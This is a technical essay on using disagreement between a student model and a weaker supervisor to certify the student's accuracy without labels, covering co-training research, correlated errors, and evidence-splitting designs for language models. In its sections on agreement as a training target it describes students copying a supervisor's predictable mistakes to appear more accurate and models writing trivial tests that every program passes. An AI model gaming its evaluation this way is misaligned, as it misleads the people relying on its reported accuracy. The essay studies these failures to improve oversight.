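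Four judges can pass the test and still be wrong together, because the test doesn't use the true labels. Suppose the judges are meant to identify course home pages, which make up 20% of a university's web pages. Another 15% are lecture notes and assignments. All four judges actually recognise whether a page has anything to do with a course, and each makes independent mistakes about that on 5% of pages. They will pass the test however many unlabelled pages we use, and their estimated error rate will be 5%. But each judge's actual error rate at identifying course home pages is 18.5%. Adding more judges of the same kind would not reveal the problem, so someone has to look at the pages.

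### Early experiments with imperfect views

In the decade after Blum and Mitchell's paper, several researchers tried co-training on data whose views were not clearly independent, mainly to see whether it still improved the classifiers, and it often did. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, Nigam and Ghani (2000) found that on text with a natural, independent split into two views, algorithms that used the split did better than those that ignored it. Where there was no natural split, an artificial one could still help.

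Dependence between the views did sometimes make existing methods unreliable. Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002) found this in *Active + Semi-Supervised Learning = Robust Multi-View Learning*, using a family of text classification problems in which they could control the correlation between the views. A method that also asked for the true labels of selected cases did better, and they suggest that these labels compensated for the correlation.

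Successful learning is weak evidence of independence. Terabe and Hashimoto (2008) randomly split the 16 attributes of a congressional voting data set into two views, 100 times. With one type of classifier, co-training reached 87.4% accuracy on the 20 most independent splits and 87.3% on the 20 least independent. With another, it reached 78.9% and 77.2%.

A certificate is much more sensitive to dependence, as an experiment on part-of-speech taggers shows. These programs mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In *Bootstrapping POS taggers using Unlabelled Data* (2003), Clark, Curran and Osborne trained two taggers on each other's output, starting from 50 hand-tagged sentences. The taggers used different algorithms but much of the same evidence, including the word itself and the two preceding tags.

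When the two taggers trained on each other's output, using a pool of 417,000 untagged sentences, their accuracy rose from 81.3% and 73.2% to 85.4% each, and their rate of agreement rose from 73% to 99%. If their errors had been independent, 99% agreement would have meant that each tagger was wrong on at most about 1% of words, but each was wrong on 14.6%. They must have given the same wrong tag to at least 13.6% of words, assuming that the text used to measure agreement was like the text used to measure accuracy. Before this training, they disagreed on 27% of words, which was still just above the higher of their two error rates, 26.8%.

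Clark and colleagues also tried choosing the training sentences that most increased agreement. They regard their results as support for the theory of Dasgupta and colleagues, in which more agreement means fewer errors. But using all the sentences worked about as well and took far less computation, so choosing for agreement seems to have added little, though its ability to reject a harmful batch may be an advantage. Clark and colleagues cite Pierce and Cardie, who studied the limitations of co-training on large language data sets in 2001, on the danger that wrong labels accumulate in later rounds. When the taggers started with a large hand-tagged collection instead of 50 sentences, co-training brought no significant improvement.

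*Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2007) reports error and disagreement rates for data with and without separate views. When the data had only one view, Wang and Zhou used two different learning algorithms on it. The table gives the rates after the last round of co-training, for the runs with the fewest starting labels.

| Data set | Separate views | Error rates of the two classifiers | Disagreement rate |
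|---|---|---|---|
| Course web pages | Yes | 11.9% and 12.7% | 14.5% |
| Advertisements | Yes | 7.9% and 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Chess endgames | No | 13.4% and 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Mushrooms | No | 13.0% and 13.4% | 2.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 42.4% and 42.4% | 8.4% |

D is an upper limit on both error rates only for the course pages. On tic-tac-toe, disagreement fell from 19.7% to 8.4% during training, while the error rates fell by less than one percentage point.

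The advertisement data show that two separate sets of features are not enough to make classifiers conditionally independent. About 14% of the cases are positive, so at these error rates conditionally independent classifiers would disagree on at least 7% of cases, even if both made all their mistakes on positives. Part of the gap between that minimum and the measured disagreement may arise because Wang and Zhou measured disagreement on a pool that included training cases, but measured errors on separate test cases.

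### Checking with a small labelled set

Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, used labelled examples to test Blum and Mitchell's assumptions. To test whether each view was enough to determine the label, they trained a classifier on that view alone and measured the classifier's accuracy. To test independence, they took the examples of one class and tried to predict each feature in one view from all the features in the other. If these predictions were much more accurate than always guessing the feature's most common value, the views were dependent.

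The researchers split the features of 30 data sets at random, 20 times each. Co-training significantly improved accuracy in 137 of the 600 splits, reduced it in 132 and made no clear difference in the rest. The measured dependence averaged 16 percentage points in the splits where co-training helped and 30 points in those where it reduced accuracy. The check was therefore somewhat useful when the researchers could use all the labels. When they used all the labels to search for the best split, co-training succeeded on 13 data sets and failed on only one.

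But someone with that many labels hardly needs co-training. Du and colleagues repeated the search using only the small labelled sets that co-training would start from, between 1/500 and 1/50 of each data set. Co-training then improved results on eight data sets and hurt them on five. On 28 of the 30 data sets, the measured dependence was about zero because there were too few examples to detect any.

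They also mixed the features of two views that were independent by construction, then tried to separate them. With 1,000 labelled examples, their best method put only one of the 20 features in the wrong view. With 20 examples, its split mixed the two views thoroughly, yet the measured dependence was zero. Even with 1,000 examples, one of the simpler methods produced a badly mixed split with zero measured dependence. The check predicts one feature at a time, so it probably misses dependence that is spread thinly over many features.

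Certifying a student takes a more sensitive check of independence than learning does. In the example from the section on shared errors, a correlation of 0.19 made a student that only tied with its supervisor look better than the supervisor. Detecting a correlation of that size 95% of the time takes roughly 350 labelled cases. With 20 labelled cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

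### Does the certificate save labels?

Suppose e_W is 20%, e_S is 10% and the errors are independent. Unlabelled cases are plentiful, so we know D is 26%, but we do not know either error rate. The table compares three ways of using n true labels to estimate how much better the student is.

| What we label | Standard error of the estimated improvement | Labels needed for ±10 points with 95% confidence |
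|---|---|---|
| Random cases, to compare student and supervisor directly | 0.50/√n | 96 |
| Random cases, to measure e_W and infer e_S from D | 0.93/√n | 335 |
| Only cases where student and supervisor disagree | 0.24/√n | 22 |

In the direct comparison, a case scores +1 if only the supervisor is wrong, −1 if only the student is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is 0.26 − 0.10² = 0.25, so the standard error of its mean is 0.50/√n.

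Inferring e_S from D is less precise because it magnifies any error in our estimate of e_W. If we overestimate e_W by one percentage point, the formula underestimates e_S by 1.33 points, so we overestimate the improvement by 2.33 points. The standard error of the e_W estimate is 0.40/√n, so the standard error of the improvement is 2.33 times that, or 0.93/√n.

The inference needs at least twice as many labels as the direct comparison if the errors are independent, the student is at least as accurate as the supervisor, and the supervisor is better than chance. Under these conditions, the variance of the direct score, e_W(1 − e_W) + e_S(1 − e_S), is at most 2e_W(1 − e_W). The inference multiplies the error in the estimate of e_W by 1 + (1 − 2e_S)/(1 − 2e_W), which is at least 2, so its variance is at least 4e_W(1 − e_W).

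We also have little reason to make the inference, because once we have true labels for the cases on which we audit the supervisor, we can usually run the student on the same cases and count its mistakes. Even a guarantee that κ is zero would then add almost nothing. With random labels and a known D, it lowers the standard error of the best estimate from 0.47/√n to 0.46/√n.

These figures assume that κ is zero. If we have to use labels to check that, the inference becomes pointless. A single equation links κ, e_S, e_W and D, so once we know D and e_W, measuring κ is the same as measuring e_S.

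Auditing the supervisor may still be worthwhile if there are many students to test. The audit takes about 330 labels, as many as ranking 15 students by labelling 22 disagreements for each. But independence then has to hold for every student, and a student that copies the supervisor more than the others do will look better than it is.

The certificate can therefore save labels only if we already have some of the information that an audit would provide. For example, a hospital may know the error rate of a diagnostic test from years of follow-up. If it also has good reason to think that κ is small, it can calculate the student's error rate from D without new labels. If the way the evidence was collected makes three judges independent, we do not need to know e_W, because their disagreement rates determine all three error rates up to a label swap. Otherwise, we have to estimate both e_W and κ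 in another setting where true labels are available.

### Carrying the numbers over to a new setting

If a researcher measures e_W and κ on labelled cases, then combines them with the disagreement rate on unlabelled cases of another kind, the researcher is assuming that e_W and κ are the same in both settings. But both can change with the mix of cases, even when the two classifiers stay the same.

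In an earlier example, the student and supervisor were each wrong on 5% of easy cases and 35% of hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard cases, both had an error rate of 20%, and κ was 2.25 points. The table shows what happens if the researcher uses these values for a different mix.

| Share of hard cases | True error rate of both | Disagreement rate | Estimated student error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
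| 20% | 11% | 16.7% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 27.5% | 20% |
| 80% | 29% | 38.3% | 38% |

When the new cases are easier, the student's error rate appears to be 2%, compared with an assumed 20% for the supervisor, even though the two are equally accurate. Harder cases make the student look worse than it is.

Researchers will often want to move from cases that people can check to harder ones that they cannot. The table suggests that this is the safer direction, but only if the two classifiers do not share more mistakes on the harder cases. Suppose both are wrong on 30% of the new cases, with an error correlation of 0.39, the average for the nine language-model judges described earlier. They then disagree on 25.6% of cases. Using the old values of e_W and κ gives an estimated student error rate of 17%, so the student wrongly appears better than its supervisor.

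If we can tell easy cases from hard ones without knowing their labels, we can measure the rates of individual and joint errors separately in each group and reweight them for the new mix. The transfer then assumes only that these rates stay the same within each group and that the student hasn't changed. Further training on the supervisor's labels can increase shared errors, as it probably did for the two taggers, and the old κ would then be too low.

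In *Adaptive View Validation* (2002), Muslea, Minton and Knoblock tried a related kind of transfer. They trained a classifier on several solved tasks to predict whether two views are compatible enough for multi-view learning on a new task. Its predictions were accurate after modest training, both for text classification and for learning rules to extract data from web pages. But its output is only yes or no, while a certificate requires a value for κ. Its predictions also depend on the new task being similar to the old ones.

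With a few true labels from the new setting, we could test whether e_W and κ carry over. But in the example with error rates of 10% and 20%, labelling about 22 disagreements would be enough to show which classifier is better. Reusing e_W and κ is therefore most useful when nobody can provide true labels, but without them we can't directly test whether the values carry over.

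## Giving a language model evidence its supervisor does not see

When true labels are scarce, the best protection against shared errors is to control what each model reads, so that κ is small from the start. The student and the supervisor can even be copies of one model. If their views are conditionally independent given the label, the copies err independently within each class, although they apply the same rule. For example, both copies may give too much weight to the word "homework", one in links and the other in page text, but within a class the misleading links and the misleading pages will coincide only by chance. The copies still share any bias towards one label, which keeps κ above zero, as in earlier examples.

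The choice of models matters more when the views share something, such as the topic. Suppose a model is wrong on 74% of cases in a tenth of all topics and on 14% in the rest, or 20% overall. If two copies of this model read evidence that is independent apart from the topic, κ is the variance of the error rate across topics, or 3.2 points. The copies disagree on 25.5% of cases, and anyone who assumed independent errors would estimate the student's error rate at 9% instead of 20%. If the student were a different model whose weak topics were unrelated to the supervisor's, κ would be zero. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their weak topics probably overlap.

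### The question both models must read

In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, the question was always whether a web page was a course home page. Most language tasks have a different question for each case. A model cannot judge the claim "the company's profits rose in 2024" without reading it, so both views must include the claim. The views are therefore dependent even if the rest of the evidence is perfectly separated, because anyone who sees one view knows which claim is in the other.

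The question can cause shared errors in several ways. Its topic determines how much prior knowledge the models have. Ambiguous wording may lead both models to the same misreading. A claim may sound so plausible that both accept it regardless of what their documents contain. Some questions are also harder than others, which has the effect described in the section on shared errors.

Asking one fixed question about every case avoids most of this, but the certificate covers only that question. If the questions vary, a researcher can at least check how much the evidence matters by running each model on the question alone. If a model gives the same answer with and without its documents in 90% of cases, giving the two models different documents can do little to make their errors independent.

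The table compares five ways of separating the evidence.

| Design | Supervisor's view | Student's view | What connects the views besides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint documents | A claim and one set of documents | The claim and another set | The claim, and any common origin of the documents |
| Tests and programs | A task description, from which it writes tests | The same description, from which it writes a program | The whole description |
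| Text and images | A written report | An image or sensor readings | Severity, and anything the writer saw in the image |
| Outcome and forecast | A question and reports from after the event | The question and information from before it | The question, and how close the outcome was |
| Outputs and representations | One model's output for a text | Another model's internal representation of the text | The whole text |

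### Disjoint documents

Two newspapers may both rely on the same press release. If the release is wrong, a student that reads one paper and a supervisor that reads the other will make the same mistake. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of cases, always because its documents are wrong, and in 30% of cases the two sets of documents have a common origin. The models are then wrong together on 3.7% of cases instead of 1%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They disagree on 12.6% of cases. If we knew that the supervisor was wrong on 10% but assumed independent errors, we would conclude from this disagreement rate that the student was wrong on only about 3%.

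Splitting documents by origin is therefore better than splitting them at random. Software that detects copied text can find reprinted articles, but it may miss an article that retells the same press release in other words. The search tool can also link the two sets, since a tool that favours documents repeating the claim's wording will bias both in the same direction. A model may also have learned about the event in training, which in effect gives it information from documents it was not shown. Using events that happened after both models were trained avoids this.

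The correlations reported earlier are for judges that read the same text, so anyone who gives the student and the supervisor disjoint documents has to measure κ on labelled cases of the same kind.

### Programs and tests

A software test runs a program on an input and passes if the output matches the expected one. If a supervisor writes the tests and a student writes the program, each test compares their answers to the same question. Two wrong answers rarely match by accident, because there are usually many possible outputs.

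In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had one model write many programs and many tests for each problem. Their method groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. It then picks a program from the highest-scoring group. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the method raised the share of problems that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved with a single program from 47.0% to 65.8%.

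The method assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently given the problem. A certificate requires them to be independent given the correct answer. This is a stronger condition because both come from the same description. Suppose a model tends to misread 10% of descriptions, and 80% of its programs and 80% of its tests for those problems follow the misreading. A random program and a random test for the same problem then share the misreading 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.64% if misreadings were unrelated across programs and tests.

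Chen and colleagues found that a weaker model failed mainly because it misread the problem descriptions. For 53 of the 164 problems, it wrote a correct program that did not end up in the top group. They attributed about 20% of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, and the rest to the model not understanding the description.

Writing more tests does not help with a misread problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derive how many more tests a correct program passes than a wrong one, on average per test:

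advantage = (share of tests that are correct) × (chance that the wrong program fails a correct test) − (share of tests that are wrong) × (chance that the wrong program passes a wrong test).

With enough tests, a correct program almost always scores higher than a wrong one if the advantage is positive, and lower if it is negative. After training with the reward that the researchers designed, wrong programs passed 36.5% of correct tests and 9.1% of wrong ones. With a simpler reward, they passed 42.2% and 14.7%. At the first pair of rates, the advantage is 0.42 if 70% of tests are correct. But these rates are averages over many problems. If only 10% of the tests for a misread problem are correct, and the wrong program passes 80% of the wrong tests, the advantage is about −0.66.

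Another leak occurs if the model sees the program before it writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five language models, choosing faults that were fairly hard to find. They asked the models for tests and counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests detected about 25% of the faults when a model wrote them from the task description alone, but about 14% when it wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation.

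Once a model had seen the code, it made little use of the description. Adding the description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not close the gap. The experiment measures the leak from code to tests, but not κ. Tests written from the description alone still missed three quarters of the faults, and the detection rate does not separate shared misreadings from tests that were wrong or incomplete for other reasons.

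Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, isolated the leak through the description by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote task descriptions and programs, and each program's output became the answer key. It later solved the tasks using only the description and the input, and trained on the solutions that matched the key.

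In the three rounds the researchers audited, the key contained the misreading in all 1,302 tasks of this kind that they could check. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model was right on at most 3% of test questions where the two readings give different answers. When a copy of the model from before the misreading was planted wrote the key programs, accuracy rose to between 23% and 58%. This is close to a best case for using a second model, because the researchers knew that the earlier copy did not have the planted error. But on a second planted misreading, about whether to count positions in a list from zero or one, the earlier copy made the same mistake in 5% to 34% of tasks.

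A second model also cannot correct an error in the question. Chauhan and colleagues asked for tasks in which the limit n did not appear in the list of numbers. The model often left n in the list and added a clause to the description, such as one stating that the limit does not count. Any model that followed that description would agree with the misreading.

### Text, images and measurements

Text and images are a more promising pair when the question is the same for every case, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. One model could read laboratory results and the other an X-ray, and neither would need a separately worded question. A misleading phrase in the laboratory results would have no counterpart in the X-ray.

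The views can still be dependent. A severe case of pneumonia may be obvious in both the X-ray and the blood tests, while a mild one is hard to see in either. If the supervisor reads a doctor's notes instead of laboratory results, those notes may draw on the X-ray, because the doctor may have looked at it before writing them. Similarly, a news photograph and its caption are not separate evidence if the caption writer relied on the photograph.

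Pan and Woodard (2025), in *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift*, analyse co-training on paired text and images theoretically. Their bound on a classifier's error subtracts a term that grows with the share of unlabelled data, the agreement between the classifiers and the independence of the views. But they assume conditional independence and illustrate the bound with simulated curves, so their work does not show how independent text and images are in practice. A certificate would also need a definite formula for the subtracted term and a way to measure independence. Pan and Woodard leave testing the bound on real data sets to future work.

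### Forecasts and outcomes

A student can forecast an event from information available beforehand, and a supervisor can later read reports of what happened. Their evidence is easy to separate by date, as long as the student's training data also end before the event. But both models still read the same question, and if it is unclear what would count as a "ceasefire", both may settle on the same wrong interpretation. Close outcomes, such as a narrow election, may also be hard both to forecast and to report correctly.

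In this design the supervisor has the easier task. If it is wrong on only 2% of cases, D is close to the student's true error rate, but the student is almost certainly not the better of the two. The model that sees the outcomes is more useful as the third judge T from the earlier section, ranking a student and a supervisor that both make forecasts. The ranking covers only questions whose outcomes are already known, and these may be easier than questions about the more distant future.

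### Two representations of the same text

*Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (Lang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) applies co-training to two models that start from the same text. In one experiment, the first model was T0, which answers questions given as written prompts, and the second was DeBERTa, a smaller language model whose internal representation of the text served as the other view. Each model labelled the cases on which it seemed most reliable, and the other trained on those labels. The researchers call the two views "highly dependent".

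| Task | T0 before co-training | T0 after | DeBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 68.9% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| CB: does the text commit its author to a statement? | 58.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 56.4% | 49.1% | 48.9% |

On RTE, T0 came close to the 90.6% it reached when trained on true labels, so dependent views can be good enough for learning. On CB, the two models ended up giving almost identical answers, although each was wrong on 32% of cases. Their disagreement rate was close to zero, so the limit e_S ≤ D would have failed badly.

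The decline on BoolQ fits Blum and Mitchell's condition that a supervisor's error rates in the two classes must add up to less than 1. The error rates added up to 0.93 for the labels that DeBERTa chose after the first round, and to 0.98 for the next set of labels from T0. With sums this close to 1, the labels would have contained almost no information about the right answers, even if the views had been ideal.

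### What the restricted student loses

The student cannot use evidence that is reserved for the supervisor. Suppose that every case has five independent clues, each of which points to the right label 80% of the time. A model that follows the majority of all five is wrong on 5.8% of cases. If the supervisor gets one clue and the student gets the other four, the supervisor is wrong on 20% and the student, if it breaks ties at random, on 10.4%. They disagree on 26% of cases, so anyone who knows the supervisor's error rate can show that the student is better. But the student's error rate is nearly twice what it would be with all five clues.

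If the student saw all five clues while training on the supervisor's labels, it would do even worse. One clue would predict those labels perfectly, so the student would learn to follow it and ignore the other four. It would be wrong on 20% of cases and never disagree with the supervisor.

A language model can also train on restricted evidence and receive the rest when people use it. The extra documents may make the model more accurate or mislead it, and the certificate for the restricted student does not cover the model's new answers. Counting the model's disagreements with the supervisor no longer helps certify those answers, because both now read the supervisor's evidence.

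We can still get a limit by comparing the model's answers with and without the extra evidence. Whenever the fully informed model is wrong and the restricted one is right, their answers differ. Hence

error rate with full evidence ≤ error rate with restricted evidence + disagreement between the two.

This holds however dependent their errors are. In the example, a model that follows all five clues differs from the restricted student on 7.7% of cases, so it is wrong on at most 18.1%. This bound is just low enough to show that the model is better than the supervisor, but it is far above the true error rate of 5.8% and cannot show that the extra clue helped.

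The certificate also covers only cases for which both bodies of evidence exist. Events that two independent sources reported are probably better documented than most, and a student may do worse on the others. In the experiment by Chauhan and colleagues, for example, only 4 of 10,924 training tasks about "at most n" used a list of numbers that did not contain n. In one run, six rounds of training with the better key brought the model to 88% accuracy on lists that did contain n. On lists that did not, its score fell from 37 out of 50 to 23, often because it now counted the next number above the limit. A certificate based only on lists that contained n would not have shown this decline.

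### Agreement as a training target

Training a student to agree with its supervisor also rewards it for repeating any of its supervisor's mistakes that it can predict from its own evidence, and this copying can look like progress. In an earlier example, the professor's unusual template made such mistakes predictable.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of cases and the student is independently wrong on 10%, so D is 26%. Now suppose the student learns to recognise a template that marks 5% of all cases, all of which the supervisor gets wrong, and starts to copy the supervisor's answers on those cases.

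| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 26% | 21.5% |
| Student's apparent error rate, assuming independence | 10% | 2.5% |
| Student's true error rate | 10% | 14.5% |

Training has increased the student's mistakes by nearly half, although it seems to have removed three quarters of them. Because the disagreement rate is still above 20%, the estimate does not become negative, which would have revealed the problem.

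If the supervisor is also trained for agreement, it and the student can agree by making the task trivial. For example, a tester can write tests that every program passes. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue that a single model that writes both the programs and the tests will do this if it can see the code. They therefore train two models with opposed goals, rewarding one for programs that pass and the other for valid tests that make them fail. This removes the incentive to agree, but their method needs correct solutions to check the tests against.

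*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests without an answer key. A selection rule such as CodeT's identifies a group of programs that is probably correct. The model is rewarded for each program in the group and for each test that a program from the group passes. It receives a further reward if slightly altered versions of that program fail the test, which discourages trivial tests.

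With the best selection rule, this raised the average coding score of a seven-billion-parameter model from 34.7% to 39.8%. When the researchers trained only the model's programming and not its testing, the score fell to between 31% and 33%. Agreement can therefore be a useful training signal if the tests improve along with the programs.

Fan and colleagues found that the share of selected programs that failed the official tests fluctuated during training and sometimes rose. A selection rule that suited the model at the start could become less suitable as the model changed. Adjusting the rule before each training step with ten labelled problems, which also served as training examples, kept this share lower and raised the coding score to 42.2%. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) likewise recommends checking whether a system's own reliability scores predict the official labels, because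 a model's tests may miss the same cases as its programs.

A certificate is safer if the student is trained on one supervisor's labels and its agreement is measured with a second supervisor, which reads a third body of evidence. A student that copies the first supervisor's mistakes will then usually disagree more with the second, unless the second makes the same mistakes. But this withholds even more evidence from the student.

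### A protocol from split to statement

Suppose a statistics office wants to know which factories closed last year. An official register will record the closures, but it takes two years to appear. Until then, the office has local newspaper articles and the accounts that companies file. A small model, the supervisor, reads the articles, and a larger one, the student, reads the accounts. All the numbers below are invented.

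1. **Define the cases.** The question is the same for every factory: did it close during the year? The population is all factories with both newspaper coverage and filed accounts.
2. **Split the evidence by origin.** The office removes articles that quote the accounts, and replaces the names of companies and places with codes so that the models cannot rely on memory.
3. **Look for leaks.** The office takes factories from an earlier year, for which the register is complete. It shows a third model the accounts of one closed factory and articles about two closed factories, and asks which article belongs with the accounts. Under conditional independence, the model can be right only half the time. It does better, mainly because both sources reveal the factory's size. The office removes the most obvious clues to size, but some remain, so it cannot assume that κ is zero.
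4. **Train and freeze the models.** The supervisor labels 10,000 factories that the office will not use again, and the student learns to predict those labels from the accounts. After this, neither model changes.
5. **Measure the errors where labels exist.** On 5,000 factories from the earlier year, the supervisor is wrong on 20%, the student on 10% and both on 3%, so κ is 1 percentage point. Allowing for sampling error, the supervisor's error rate is at least 18.6% and κ is at most 1.5 points, each with 99% confidence.
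6. **Count disagreements on the new cases.** The models disagree on 24% of 20,000 factories from last year. With 99% confidence, the true rate is at most 25.1%.
7. **Apply the corrected test.** D + 2κ is at most 28.1%. The threshold 2e_W(1 − e_W) is at least 30.3%, so the student is better. Its own error rate is at most (0.251 + 0.030 − 0.186)/(1 − 0.372), or about 15.2%.

The register shows that the student was better in the earlier year. The count of disagreements extends this result to a year without labels, assuming that the supervisor has not become more accurate and that κ has not grown. If the other limits hold, the student is still better even if κ rises to 2.6 points, or if the supervisor's error rate falls to 17%. The office should also repeat the comparison for large and small factories separately, since a different mix of sizes could change both numbers.

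The final statement has to include the conditions under which it holds. For factories with both newspaper coverage and filed accounts, the student, reading only the accounts, was wrong about last year's closures in at most 15.2% of cases. The supervisor, reading only the articles, was wrong in at least 18.6%. All the limits hold together with 97% confidence, provided that the supervisor's error rate is no lower, and κ no higher, than the limits from the earlier year. The office can check both assumptions directly when the register for last year appears. If it retrains the student or lets it read the articles too, it needs a new certificate.
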